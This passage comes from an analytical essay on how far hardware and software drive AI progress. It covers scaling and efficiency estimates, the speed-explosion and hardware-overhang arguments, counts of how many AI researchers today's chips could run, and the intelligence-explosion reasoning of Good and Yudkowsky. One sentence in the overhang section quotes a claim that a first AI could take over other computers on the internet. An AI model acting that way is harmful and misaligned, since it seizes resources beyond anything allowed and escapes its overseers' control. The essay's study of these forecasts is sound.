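Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer. The better division of compute between parameters and text that Hoffmann's group worked out multiplies this gain by 3.7, and all the other improvements multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of it in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

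The measured pace of software progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs of the same compute rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. The comparison with LSTMs shows exponential software progress even though nobody in the example invents anything new after the first model.

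Some of the software gain should therefore be attributed to the growth in compute, but this strengthens the hardware-alone claim only a little. Even if compute growth caused the whole software gain, cheaper chips would account for only 0.58 of the 2.38 yearly doublings in physical compute. Their share of progress would rise from 14% to 24%, and bigger budgets would account for the other 76%.

The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain too. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the calculation extends the curves across several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot. The Transformer also can't easily explain software gains since 2023, because the LLaMA models in the comparison by Ho and colleagues were already Transformers.

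Better data may explain more of the recent gains. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points to the shift from raw web pages towards carefully filtered text and text written by other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with combinations of seven recipes and seven public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

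Patel and Han used small models, which may benefit more from clean text than large ones do. They also warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Many inventions kept very large training runs from failing or let them fit into memory. These benefits don't show up as efficiency gains in a small experiment, but without them developers might have been unable to use the hardware they bought.

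| Source | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute for a given loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions at the growing scale of notable models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× | Depends strongly on the LSTM's exponent |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
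| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given capability, models up to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Least compute that reaches a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× for its forecast of 20× |

### How much compute explains differences between models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) asked why some models score better than others. For 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, they related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed the remaining variation in scores to the individual models.

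Across all the models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Efficiency differed by up to 61-fold between developers, and it also varied between models from the same developer. At the frontier, though, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. By their figures, training compute rose about 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. That increase was enough to account for the whole improvement.

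These frontier figures probably overstate the growth in compute. They start from Llama 2 70B in 2023, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a better model with an estimated 25 times as much training compute. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from a third-party website, while Epoch AI's largest estimate for any training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used no more than that, compute still explains about 88% of the improvement over Llama 2, so the main conclusion still holds.

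But compute is not the same as hardware progress. In the analysis by Mertens and colleagues, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, a fixed budget would have bought about 1.9 times as much compute, which adds 0.22 to the log-odds. That would have raised Llama 2's score from 30.2% to about 35%, compared with GPT-4.5's 84.6%.

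Software mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold. The analysis leaves out models that reason at length before answering, because Mertens and colleagues had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. When the ten excluded models are included, frontier progress appears to depend somewhat less on compute.

### Did hardware set the pace?

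AlexNet is the best historical case for the claim that hardware sets the pace of AI progress. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. It made errors on 15.3% of them, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The basic design, a convolutional network that learns from its errors, dated from the 1980s. Faster chips had made an old idea work, as Moravec would have expected. But the researchers also used some newer training techniques and 1.2 million labelled photographs, a collection that hadn't existed a few years earlier.

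Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error in machines, generalised from such cases in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that building human knowledge into programs helps at first, but that the general methods of search and learning eventually win because they improve as computation gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Search and learning are software that someone has to write, so his argument doesn't support the hardware-alone claim. He predicted which software would succeed once computing is cheap, but not how long it would take to write.

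Scaling laws also gave developers a financial reason to seek progress through more hardware. Developers could train a few small models and extrapolate from their results to estimate how well a large one would perform before paying to train it. Spending on extra compute became a fairly reliable way to improve models, while a search for new ideas might produce nothing.

A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues, much as Moravec did, that hardware sets the pace of progress, because without cheaper computing researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind most of the clever algorithms. Current budgets fit this argument, since Epoch AI reports that final training runs account for only a minority of AI companies' spending on compute for research and development.

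Gundlach and colleagues give another reason why slow computers delay ideas. A method that works well only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, and researchers without large computers may drop it.

However, their own results suggest that the Transformer, the most valuable invention in the accounting, arrived years after the hardware was good enough. When trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern Transformer was already nearly eight times as efficient as an LSTM. Training AlexNet took roughly 500 times as much compute as that, so a group with AlexNet's two graphics cards could in principle have discovered the advantage in 2012, five years before Google's researchers published the design. Hindsight makes this look easier than it would have been, since a 2012 group would not have known what to try or how to tune the model.

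### Better models from less training compute

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Its performance was still consistent with the scaling laws. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a curve to eight Llama models from 2024 and extended it to the tenfold increase in compute between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the curve predicted. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute should add 0.39 units, and GPT-4.5 gained 0.49.

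Developers had meanwhile found a way to improve models with less compute. After a model has learned to predict text, they can train it further by rewarding correct solutions to problems, which teaches it to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI concentrated on this later training for GPT-5 and started from a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5, a year's worth of frontier progress within six months. More training compute can't explain the gain, because GPT-5 very likely took less in total.

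The trend for the whole field shows the same change. Models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index since September 2024, against 14 for the best models overall. Ho and colleagues also tested their own series for a break and found that progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024. The exact month means little, because their method had an average false-alarm rate of 38% on simulated data with no acceleration. But price-performance had barely moved for more than a year before that date, so a burst of cheaper computing could not have caused a speed-up.

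Reasoning models do need more computing each time someone uses them, so cheaper hardware matters to their users even if the training run is smaller. *The Price of Progress* shows that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Chips that improve by 49% a year would account for between a sixth and a quarter of that fall. The rest would come from better methods, smaller models and competition between sellers.

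Peak arithmetic speed and the usual price-performance figure may understate how much recent hardware has improved for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Limits on supply in 2026

Training compute can't keep growing 5-fold a year for long if the supply of chips grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Training runs also get about 1.4 times longer each year, which makes up part of the difference. To make up the rest while total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, developers must increase the share of the world's chips they put into a single run by about 37% a year.

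Longer training runs will soon stop contributing to compute growth. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027 and gives economic reasons not to extend them further. After that, if the supply of chips keeps growing at the same rate, the largest run's share of all chips would have to nearly double every year for training compute to keep growing 5-fold a year.

Epoch AI found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited chip production in 2025 more than the capacity of processor factories did. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. More spending can relieve such shortages, but only as quickly as manufacturers can add capacity.

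Building data centres and supplying them with power also takes time. The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and take around two years to build. The biggest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest single site would grow a little over 2-fold a year. Developers can connect several sites for one training run, so the size of a single site isn't a firm limit, but it makes 5-fold annual growth harder to sustain.

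Epoch nevertheless expects the trends to continue through 2030. Mertens and colleagues are more doubtful and think frontier progress could slow significantly if compute growth falters. Gundlach and colleagues add that methods might then improve more slowly too, because developers could neither discover nor use gains that appear only at larger scale.

The slope and software gain from the LLaMA comparison allow a rough estimate of the effect. The table gives capability units a year, first with software gains continuing at 0.297 units, then with software gains shrinking in proportion to the growth in compute:

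| Growth in training compute | From compute alone | Total, software gains unaffected | Total, software gains shrink too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year, the trend since 2020 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2.5× a year, in line with chip sales | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 1.49× a year, a fixed budget | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

If compute grew only as fast as chip sales, progress would continue at 57% to 80% of its current pace. With a fixed budget, it would fall to between a quarter and two thirds of the current pace, and most of the remaining progress would come from software. The right-hand column is deliberately pessimistic. Capabilities rose in 2025 with little growth in training compute, and Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks this is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Forecasts in which AI systems take over the research depend even more on whether software can keep improving without more compute.

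## Faster thinking and many copies: the speed-up and hardware overhang arguments

So far, cheaper hardware by itself has improved AI slowly. That could change once AI systems can do research, because better computers would then let AI researchers think faster or run in greater numbers. In the speed-up argument for a rapid takeoff, AI researchers design the chips they run on, and so speed up their own thinking. In the hardware overhang argument, human-level software may arrive when there are already enough computers to run millions of copies.

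### The speed explosion

Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AI researchers as good as human ones take over the job. After two years their computers run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of thinking in one year, and the two years' worth after that in six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The sum never exceeds four, so computers would become infinitely fast four years after AI researchers reached the human level. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion". Yudkowsky (1996) put the argument to the Extropians, a futurist mailing list, and concluded that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". In an article that year he predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later marked the article obsolete and abandoned the argument based on hardware trends.

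The argument doesn't require a machine cleverer than a person. Another member of the list wrote that once computers are about as intelligent as people, advances in speed alone will be enough. The acceleration comes from feedback, because each generation of chips adds to the amount of thinking that goes into the next. The hardware-alone claim leaves out this feedback because it holds research effort fixed.

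Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence and points out that either could grow without the other. He also imagines a case in which they grow together, where every two years of thought produces a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After seven rounds, which would take a little under four years in total, the machine would be 128 times as fast but only about twice as intelligent.

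The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled the number of researchers instead of their speed. In his equations, c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and equals 1 when t = 0. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the human community:

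dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. Computing in turn gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that a community of size 1 doubles price-performance every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because c is squared, it becomes infinite after a finite time, which is about 11 years when R is 0.1. Ten times the spending shortens this to between four and five years, and a tenth of the spending lengthens it to a little over 21.

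Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 in 2025. His forecast was good, since $10,000 in 2026 buys roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is probably enough to match a brain by Carlsmith's estimate. Ten thousand such machines, Solomonoff's equivalent of the human community, would cost $100 million, so a budget of $10 million a year gives R = 0.1. He didn't take the infinity literally, but he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He was much less sure when the software would exist, because he thought a general theory of problem solving might take from one to fifty years.

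The equations leave out the time it takes to produce new hardware. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, puts OpenAI's spending on compute at about $13 billion a year by the middle of that year. That would make R about 130, and c would become infinite in under six months, which is too little time to design, manufacture and install even one new generation of chips.

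### Waiting for the factory

A chip factory doesn't run faster because the designers think faster. Suppose that the original two years consist of one year of thought and one year of fabrication. Only the year of thought shrinks:

| Doubling | Speed of the researchers | Time if the work is all thought | Time with a year of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 2× | 1 year | 1.5 years |
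| Third | 4× | 6 months | 1.25 years |
| Fourth | 8× | 3 months | 1.125 years |
| Eighth | 128× | 6 days | 1.008 years |
| All eight together | | 3.98 years | 9.99 years |

Computer speed settles into doubling every year, which is steady exponential growth at twice the old rate. After ten years, computers are 256 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times if human researchers had worked alone.

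If fabrication takes a fraction f of the original cycle, progress can never run more than 1/f times as fast as before. A fixed delay therefore rules out an infinite speed-up but not a very large one. If fabrication took five weeks of the original two years, computers would end up doubling in speed every five weeks.

Real delays are much longer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. This is one reason they focus on software, which a company can use almost immediately.

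The philosopher Toby Ord generalises the point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time", and proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if these times shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. The size of each improvement hardly matters, as long as the improvements add up without limit. Moravec had found a similar threshold. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. If it is only n times as fast, they add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

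Ord doubts that any real generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the technology that prints today's finest chips could take decades, while better training methods take months. Changes to the software tools around a model can take seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate for a while, settle into faster exponential growth, and then level off.

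Hanson replied on the same day as Yudkowsky's post that computer power is not smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for one doubling every two subjective years. History suggests that each doubling would take more thought. Chan and colleagues note that maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware has required substantially more research labour over time.

Suppose that each doubling takes m times as much thought as the last, and there is no fabrication delay. The researchers think twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes m/2 times as long as the last. If m is 1.5, the series becomes 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + …, and its sum is eight years instead of four. If m is 2, every doubling takes two years and progress does not accelerate, and if m is above 2, progress slows down.

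Better chips may not make individual AI systems that do research think much faster. Because AI chips do many calculations at once, doubling their performance may be more useful for running twice as many copies of a model than for running one copy at twice the speed.

### When software comes last

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time developers have the software. Vinge had implied something similar when he expected software to lag behind hardware.

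In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a version of the hardware-pacing claim that they found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. In this version, the software probably follows within two decades of cheap brain-level hardware, and human-level AI arrives before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about their conference talk, Sandberg (2010) accepted that the hardware was likely to arrive but doubted that the software would come with it.

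If hardware is the last thing missing, he reasoned, the first human-level AI will need roughly the most powerful computer its developers can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies, and an intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the last thing missing, hardware will have kept improving, so developers can run many copies, or faster and larger versions, as soon as the program works.

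The later the software arrives, the more copies a given budget can run. If price-performance grows by 49% a year, Epoch AI's figure, a budget that could have paid for one copy will pay for 54 copies ten years later, about 2,900 after twenty years and about 157,000 after thirty. A blog post, *Future technology* (2011), quotes the claim that the first AI could also take over other computers on the internet. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon repeated the overhang argument in 2012, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a much larger audience.

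This argument reverses the conclusion usually drawn from Moravec's curve. If hardware sets the date of human-level AI, as Moravec thought, takeoff should begin slowly because computing power is scarce, but takeoff is fastest when hardware has been sufficient for decades and something else sets the date. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

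Moravec's own forecast falls between these cases, because he based his date on when human-level computing would cost $1,000. At that price, a company with $1 billion could run a million copies. But the same company could have afforded a single copy 20 doublings earlier, or about 30 years at 18 months per doubling. His date therefore implies an overhang, unless the software arrives long before the $1,000 computer. He had reason to expect a wait, since he thought progress needs many researchers with their own fast machines, but the wait makes his forecast less gradual than his picture of slowly rising water suggests.

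Sandberg's main evidence for a software bottleneck was that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He blamed steps that have to happen one after another, such as having rare insights and waiting for experimental results. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

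This explanation creates a problem for the overhang argument. If a research community ten times larger doesn't get results ten times sooner, a million copies of a human-level researcher won't get them a million times sooner either. Running the copies faster would help with the thinking but not with slow experiments. Predicting a sharp takeoff requires assuming that extra researchers will help far more after human-level AI than they did before it. That could be true if the copies share what they learn much better than people do, or if the work that remains by then is easier to divide.

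### How many researchers could today's chips run?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce that one company could run if its AI systems were as good at AI research as human experts. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. That gives

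10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier AI companies currently employ thousands.

The method comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. It first divided the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day that OpenAI's chips for running models could do by the 100 to 600 billion FLOP that GPT-5 probably needed per token, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It then multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other software that uses OpenAI's models, which gave 20 trillion.

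Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the token supply would equal about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the same supply would equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Chan and colleagues say their estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. The benchmark can't confirm this, because it counts the tokens models produced while attempting the tasks, and an expert-level system might need many more. A comparison with the brain suggests that the assumption is generous. At GPT-5's estimated FLOP per token, producing 5 × 10⁵ tokens a day takes between 0.6 and 3.5 trillion FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain.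 If each AI worker needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s instead, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 workers. At 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range, they could run about 1,200, fewer than the companies' present staff.

Twenty million researchers would also need work they can do in parallel. Economists often assume that a research community's output is proportional to Lᵏ, where L is the number of researchers and k is at most 1 because people duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If the workforce grows from 2,000 to 20 million, output rises 10,000-fold when k is 1, but only 100-fold when k is 0.5 and tenfold when k is 0.25. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, so their results are weak evidence about such a jump.

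In a July 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Solomonoff was more optimistic because he expected the parts of one large machine to share all their information, so that n times the computing power would make it much more than n times as productive. However, copies of current models mostly exchange text, much as human colleagues do.

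OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of the company's own daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several agents, equivalent to two or three agents working around the clock for each person. People can divide some of their work among agents, but this is a long way from coordinating thousands of them on one research problem.

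The computing power is also needed to serve customers. The estimate based on ChatGPT messages counts tokens that OpenAI was already generating for them, and this count falls within the range of what the company's chips could produce. Using all those chips for research would mean shutting down the products that help pay for them.

The new researchers would also need chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 and used about 44% of them to run models, which leaves about 620,000 for training and experiments. If 20 million AI researchers shared these, there would be one chip for every 32 researchers, whereas 5,000 human researchers would have more than 120 chips each. The AI researchers could compensate by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones, but their output is unlikely to grow in proportion to their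 numbers.

### Training at the limit of the hardware

In the original overhang scenario, computing power accumulates while researchers look for the right program. With language models, developers instead kept buying more chips for ever larger training runs. By Sandberg's reasoning, human-level AI produced this way should arrive with little computing power to spare.

But his reasoning leaves out the much larger amount of computing power that training takes. Training takes about 6ND FLOP for N parameters and D tokens, while generating one token takes about 2N. With the compute from its own training run, a model can therefore generate

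6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

or three times as much text as it learned from. Take an imaginary model that learned from 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could then generate 600 billion tokens a day, which Chan and colleagues' conversion turns into 1.2 million researchers. The real number would probably be lower, because chips that generate text often have to wait for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that they reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed. Still, a company that has just trained such a model can run a very large number of copies without buying another chip.

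Developers now train models with about as much computing power as they can get, which has removed a different part of the overhang. Companies put new AI chips to work as soon as they can get them, so the world doesn't have decades' worth of suitable chips sitting idle. Ordinary home computers are poor substitutes because most have too little memory for the largest models. A developer that reaches human-level AI might still obtain several times more computing power by outbidding other users, but it couldn't expect the thousandfold surplus that twenty or thirty years of waiting would have produced.

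Better software can create an overhang where none existed. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If the price of running a human-level system fell as fast, the budget that first paid for one copy would pay for 25 to 100 copies two years later, while cheaper hardware alone would allow about two. An early, hardware-limited takeoff could therefore speed up much sooner than Sandberg expected, though most of the increase would come from better software.

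The overhang argument is also strongest if human-level software arrives all at once. Companies in 2026 already run models on an enormous scale, and those models can do some research tasks but not others. If a single missing ability, such as judging which experiments are worth running, is limiting the rest of the research, a new model with that ability could abruptly make every copy much more useful. If the missing abilities arrive one by one, the useful AI workforce will grow gradually, one task at a time, even if there are enough chips to run 20 million AI researchers.

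## Good and Yudkowsky: machines that design better machines

Extra copies and faster chips multiply the researchers a company already has. I. J. Good's argument is about better researchers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reached what he called an "intelligence explosion" in a few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
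2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine can do the same, and so can its successors, until they leave human intelligence far behind.

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Good and notes that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

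None of these steps involves a trend in computing power. Good discussed hardware only to work out what the machine would look like and cost. He thought simulating a whole brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that learned from rewards and punishments and handled ordinary language with ease. That description has proved much more accurate than his dates. Good (1962) guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and three years later he thought it more likely than not to arrive before the end of the century. The missed dates don't refute his argument, because it concerns what would follow from such a machine, whenever someone builds it.

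The argument doesn't include a rate of improvement either. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. A thousandfold improvement then takes 73 generations, which is about six years if each generation takes a month and more than seven centuries if each takes ten years. If the gain halves every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines never get more than 22% better than the first one. Predicting an explosion requires an additional premise about how much each improvement helps with the next.

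Good only hinted at such a premise. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no reason for expecting so much from a doubling, and language models have gained far less from one. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, doubling the training compute adds about a ninth of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

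Chalmers stated the premise explicitly. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As support, he pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. This last point weakens Chalmers's thesis but equally supports Good's conclusion, because a machine might need to surpass people only at designing AI, not at everything.

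### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats the missing premise as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more or faster computers, or better algorithms, all of which let it think better. Yudkowsky calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and illustrates why its size matters with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

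Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the pile produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of the fission products. The others, called prompt neutrons, gave a k of only 0.9946 on their own, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons allowed. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

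The delay before reinvestment therefore matters as much as the return, which is another reason to expect more from better software than from new chips. Yudkowsky describes three regimes:

| Return | Name | Reason to expect it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Fizzle | Steady gains in performance need exponentially growing effort | Even millions of brilliant machines add little, and life continues mostly as before |
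| k slightly above 1 | Combustion | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries, and grows roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work |
| k far above 1, with short delays | Explosion | People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in better brains, but an AI could | One system improves itself far beyond everyone else |

In a fizzle, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself might gain only log w. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work yield a gain of 6. Adding that 6 to the million and trying again yields 6.0000026, so the second round adds almost nothing.

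### What the evolution of human brains suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle comes from human ancestors. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better design. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, he argues, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, humans would have appeared much sooner. By his dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had become ten times harder to find at each stage, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

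He also draws evidence from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, a mutation that allowed the same thinking on less energy should have led to a smaller brain, with the spare energy going to other organs. Brains grew instead, which suggests that better designs made additional brain tissue more useful.

Natural selection might have started to favour intelligence much more strongly in this period, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably did intensify, but argues that this could hide only so much. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. In a population of 100,000, an advantage of 3% gives a 6% chance and 768 generations. An advantage of 0.3% gives a 0.6% chance and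 7,680 generations, or almost 200,000 years at 25 years per generation. So if the benefits of individual improvements had collapsed, evolution would have had trouble improving brains at all.

To get from fossils to AI, Yudkowsky "folds in" the curve. Natural selection pushed on brains from outside, but an AI that improves itself pushes harder as it gets better. One way to write this is to let P be the total design effort so far and I the intelligence it has produced:

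I = aPᵐ

If the AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence, then

dP/dt = bI = abPᵐ

When m is 1, both effort and intelligence grow exponentially. When m is above 1, they become infinite at a finite date in the model. When m is 1/2, intelligence grows only linearly, even though the AI reinvests everything. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection followed a linear or slightly steeper curve, which corresponds to an m of 1 or a little more. Even if he is right, fossils are evidence only about the shape of the growth. They can't be used to estimate its speed, because that requires b, which depends on how quickly an AI's work turns into improvements.

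It's also hard to infer intelligence from the fossils. They come from one lineage, brain size is a crude measure, and much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people pass on. Humans developed all of modern technology with essentially unchanged brains. Yudkowsky recognises that it's hard to separate the contribution of cleverer individuals from the one-time gain of being able to accumulate knowledge. If that one-time gain explains much of the progress, the comparison is a poor guide to what comes next, because a language model trained on humanity's writing already has a large part of it.

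Because only a fourfold increase in brain size accompanied an enormous gain in ability, Yudkowsky infers that an AI might advance a long way on existing computers. He has little interest in the next generation of chips, because an AI choosing investments would prefer quick returns. A method that multiplies its abilities by 1.001 every hour would increase them more than 6,000-fold in a year, compared with 100-fold from a year-long hardware project. His employer, then called the Singularity Institute, similarly suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, not one "that will fall to Moore's Law".

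### Moore's law with different engineers

When Yudkowsky first met Kurzweil, he asked about a graph on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same trend. He asked why the trend would stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power to work on it. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the minds became better at improving them.

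Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect Moore's law to keep its eighteen-month doubling time if much faster minds did the engineering. Human engineers, whose brains run at a constant speed, produced the curve by solving one problem after another, so the doubling time depends on them and is not fixed by nature. He imagined engineers who think a million times faster, getting through a year's thought in 31 seconds and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in 20.9 hours. He thought it would be strange if they still needed eighteen months for their next chip.

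He compares this with a problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US Federal Reserve tried to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, employers and workers changed their expectations and the old relationship no longer held. A regular curve can be safely extended only while its causes stay the same.

This argument undermines any forecast that extends Moore's law past human-level AI, as Kurzweil's does. It doesn't show that chips would improve much faster, since Yudkowsky allows that even very fast engineers may have to wait for things to happen in the outside world.

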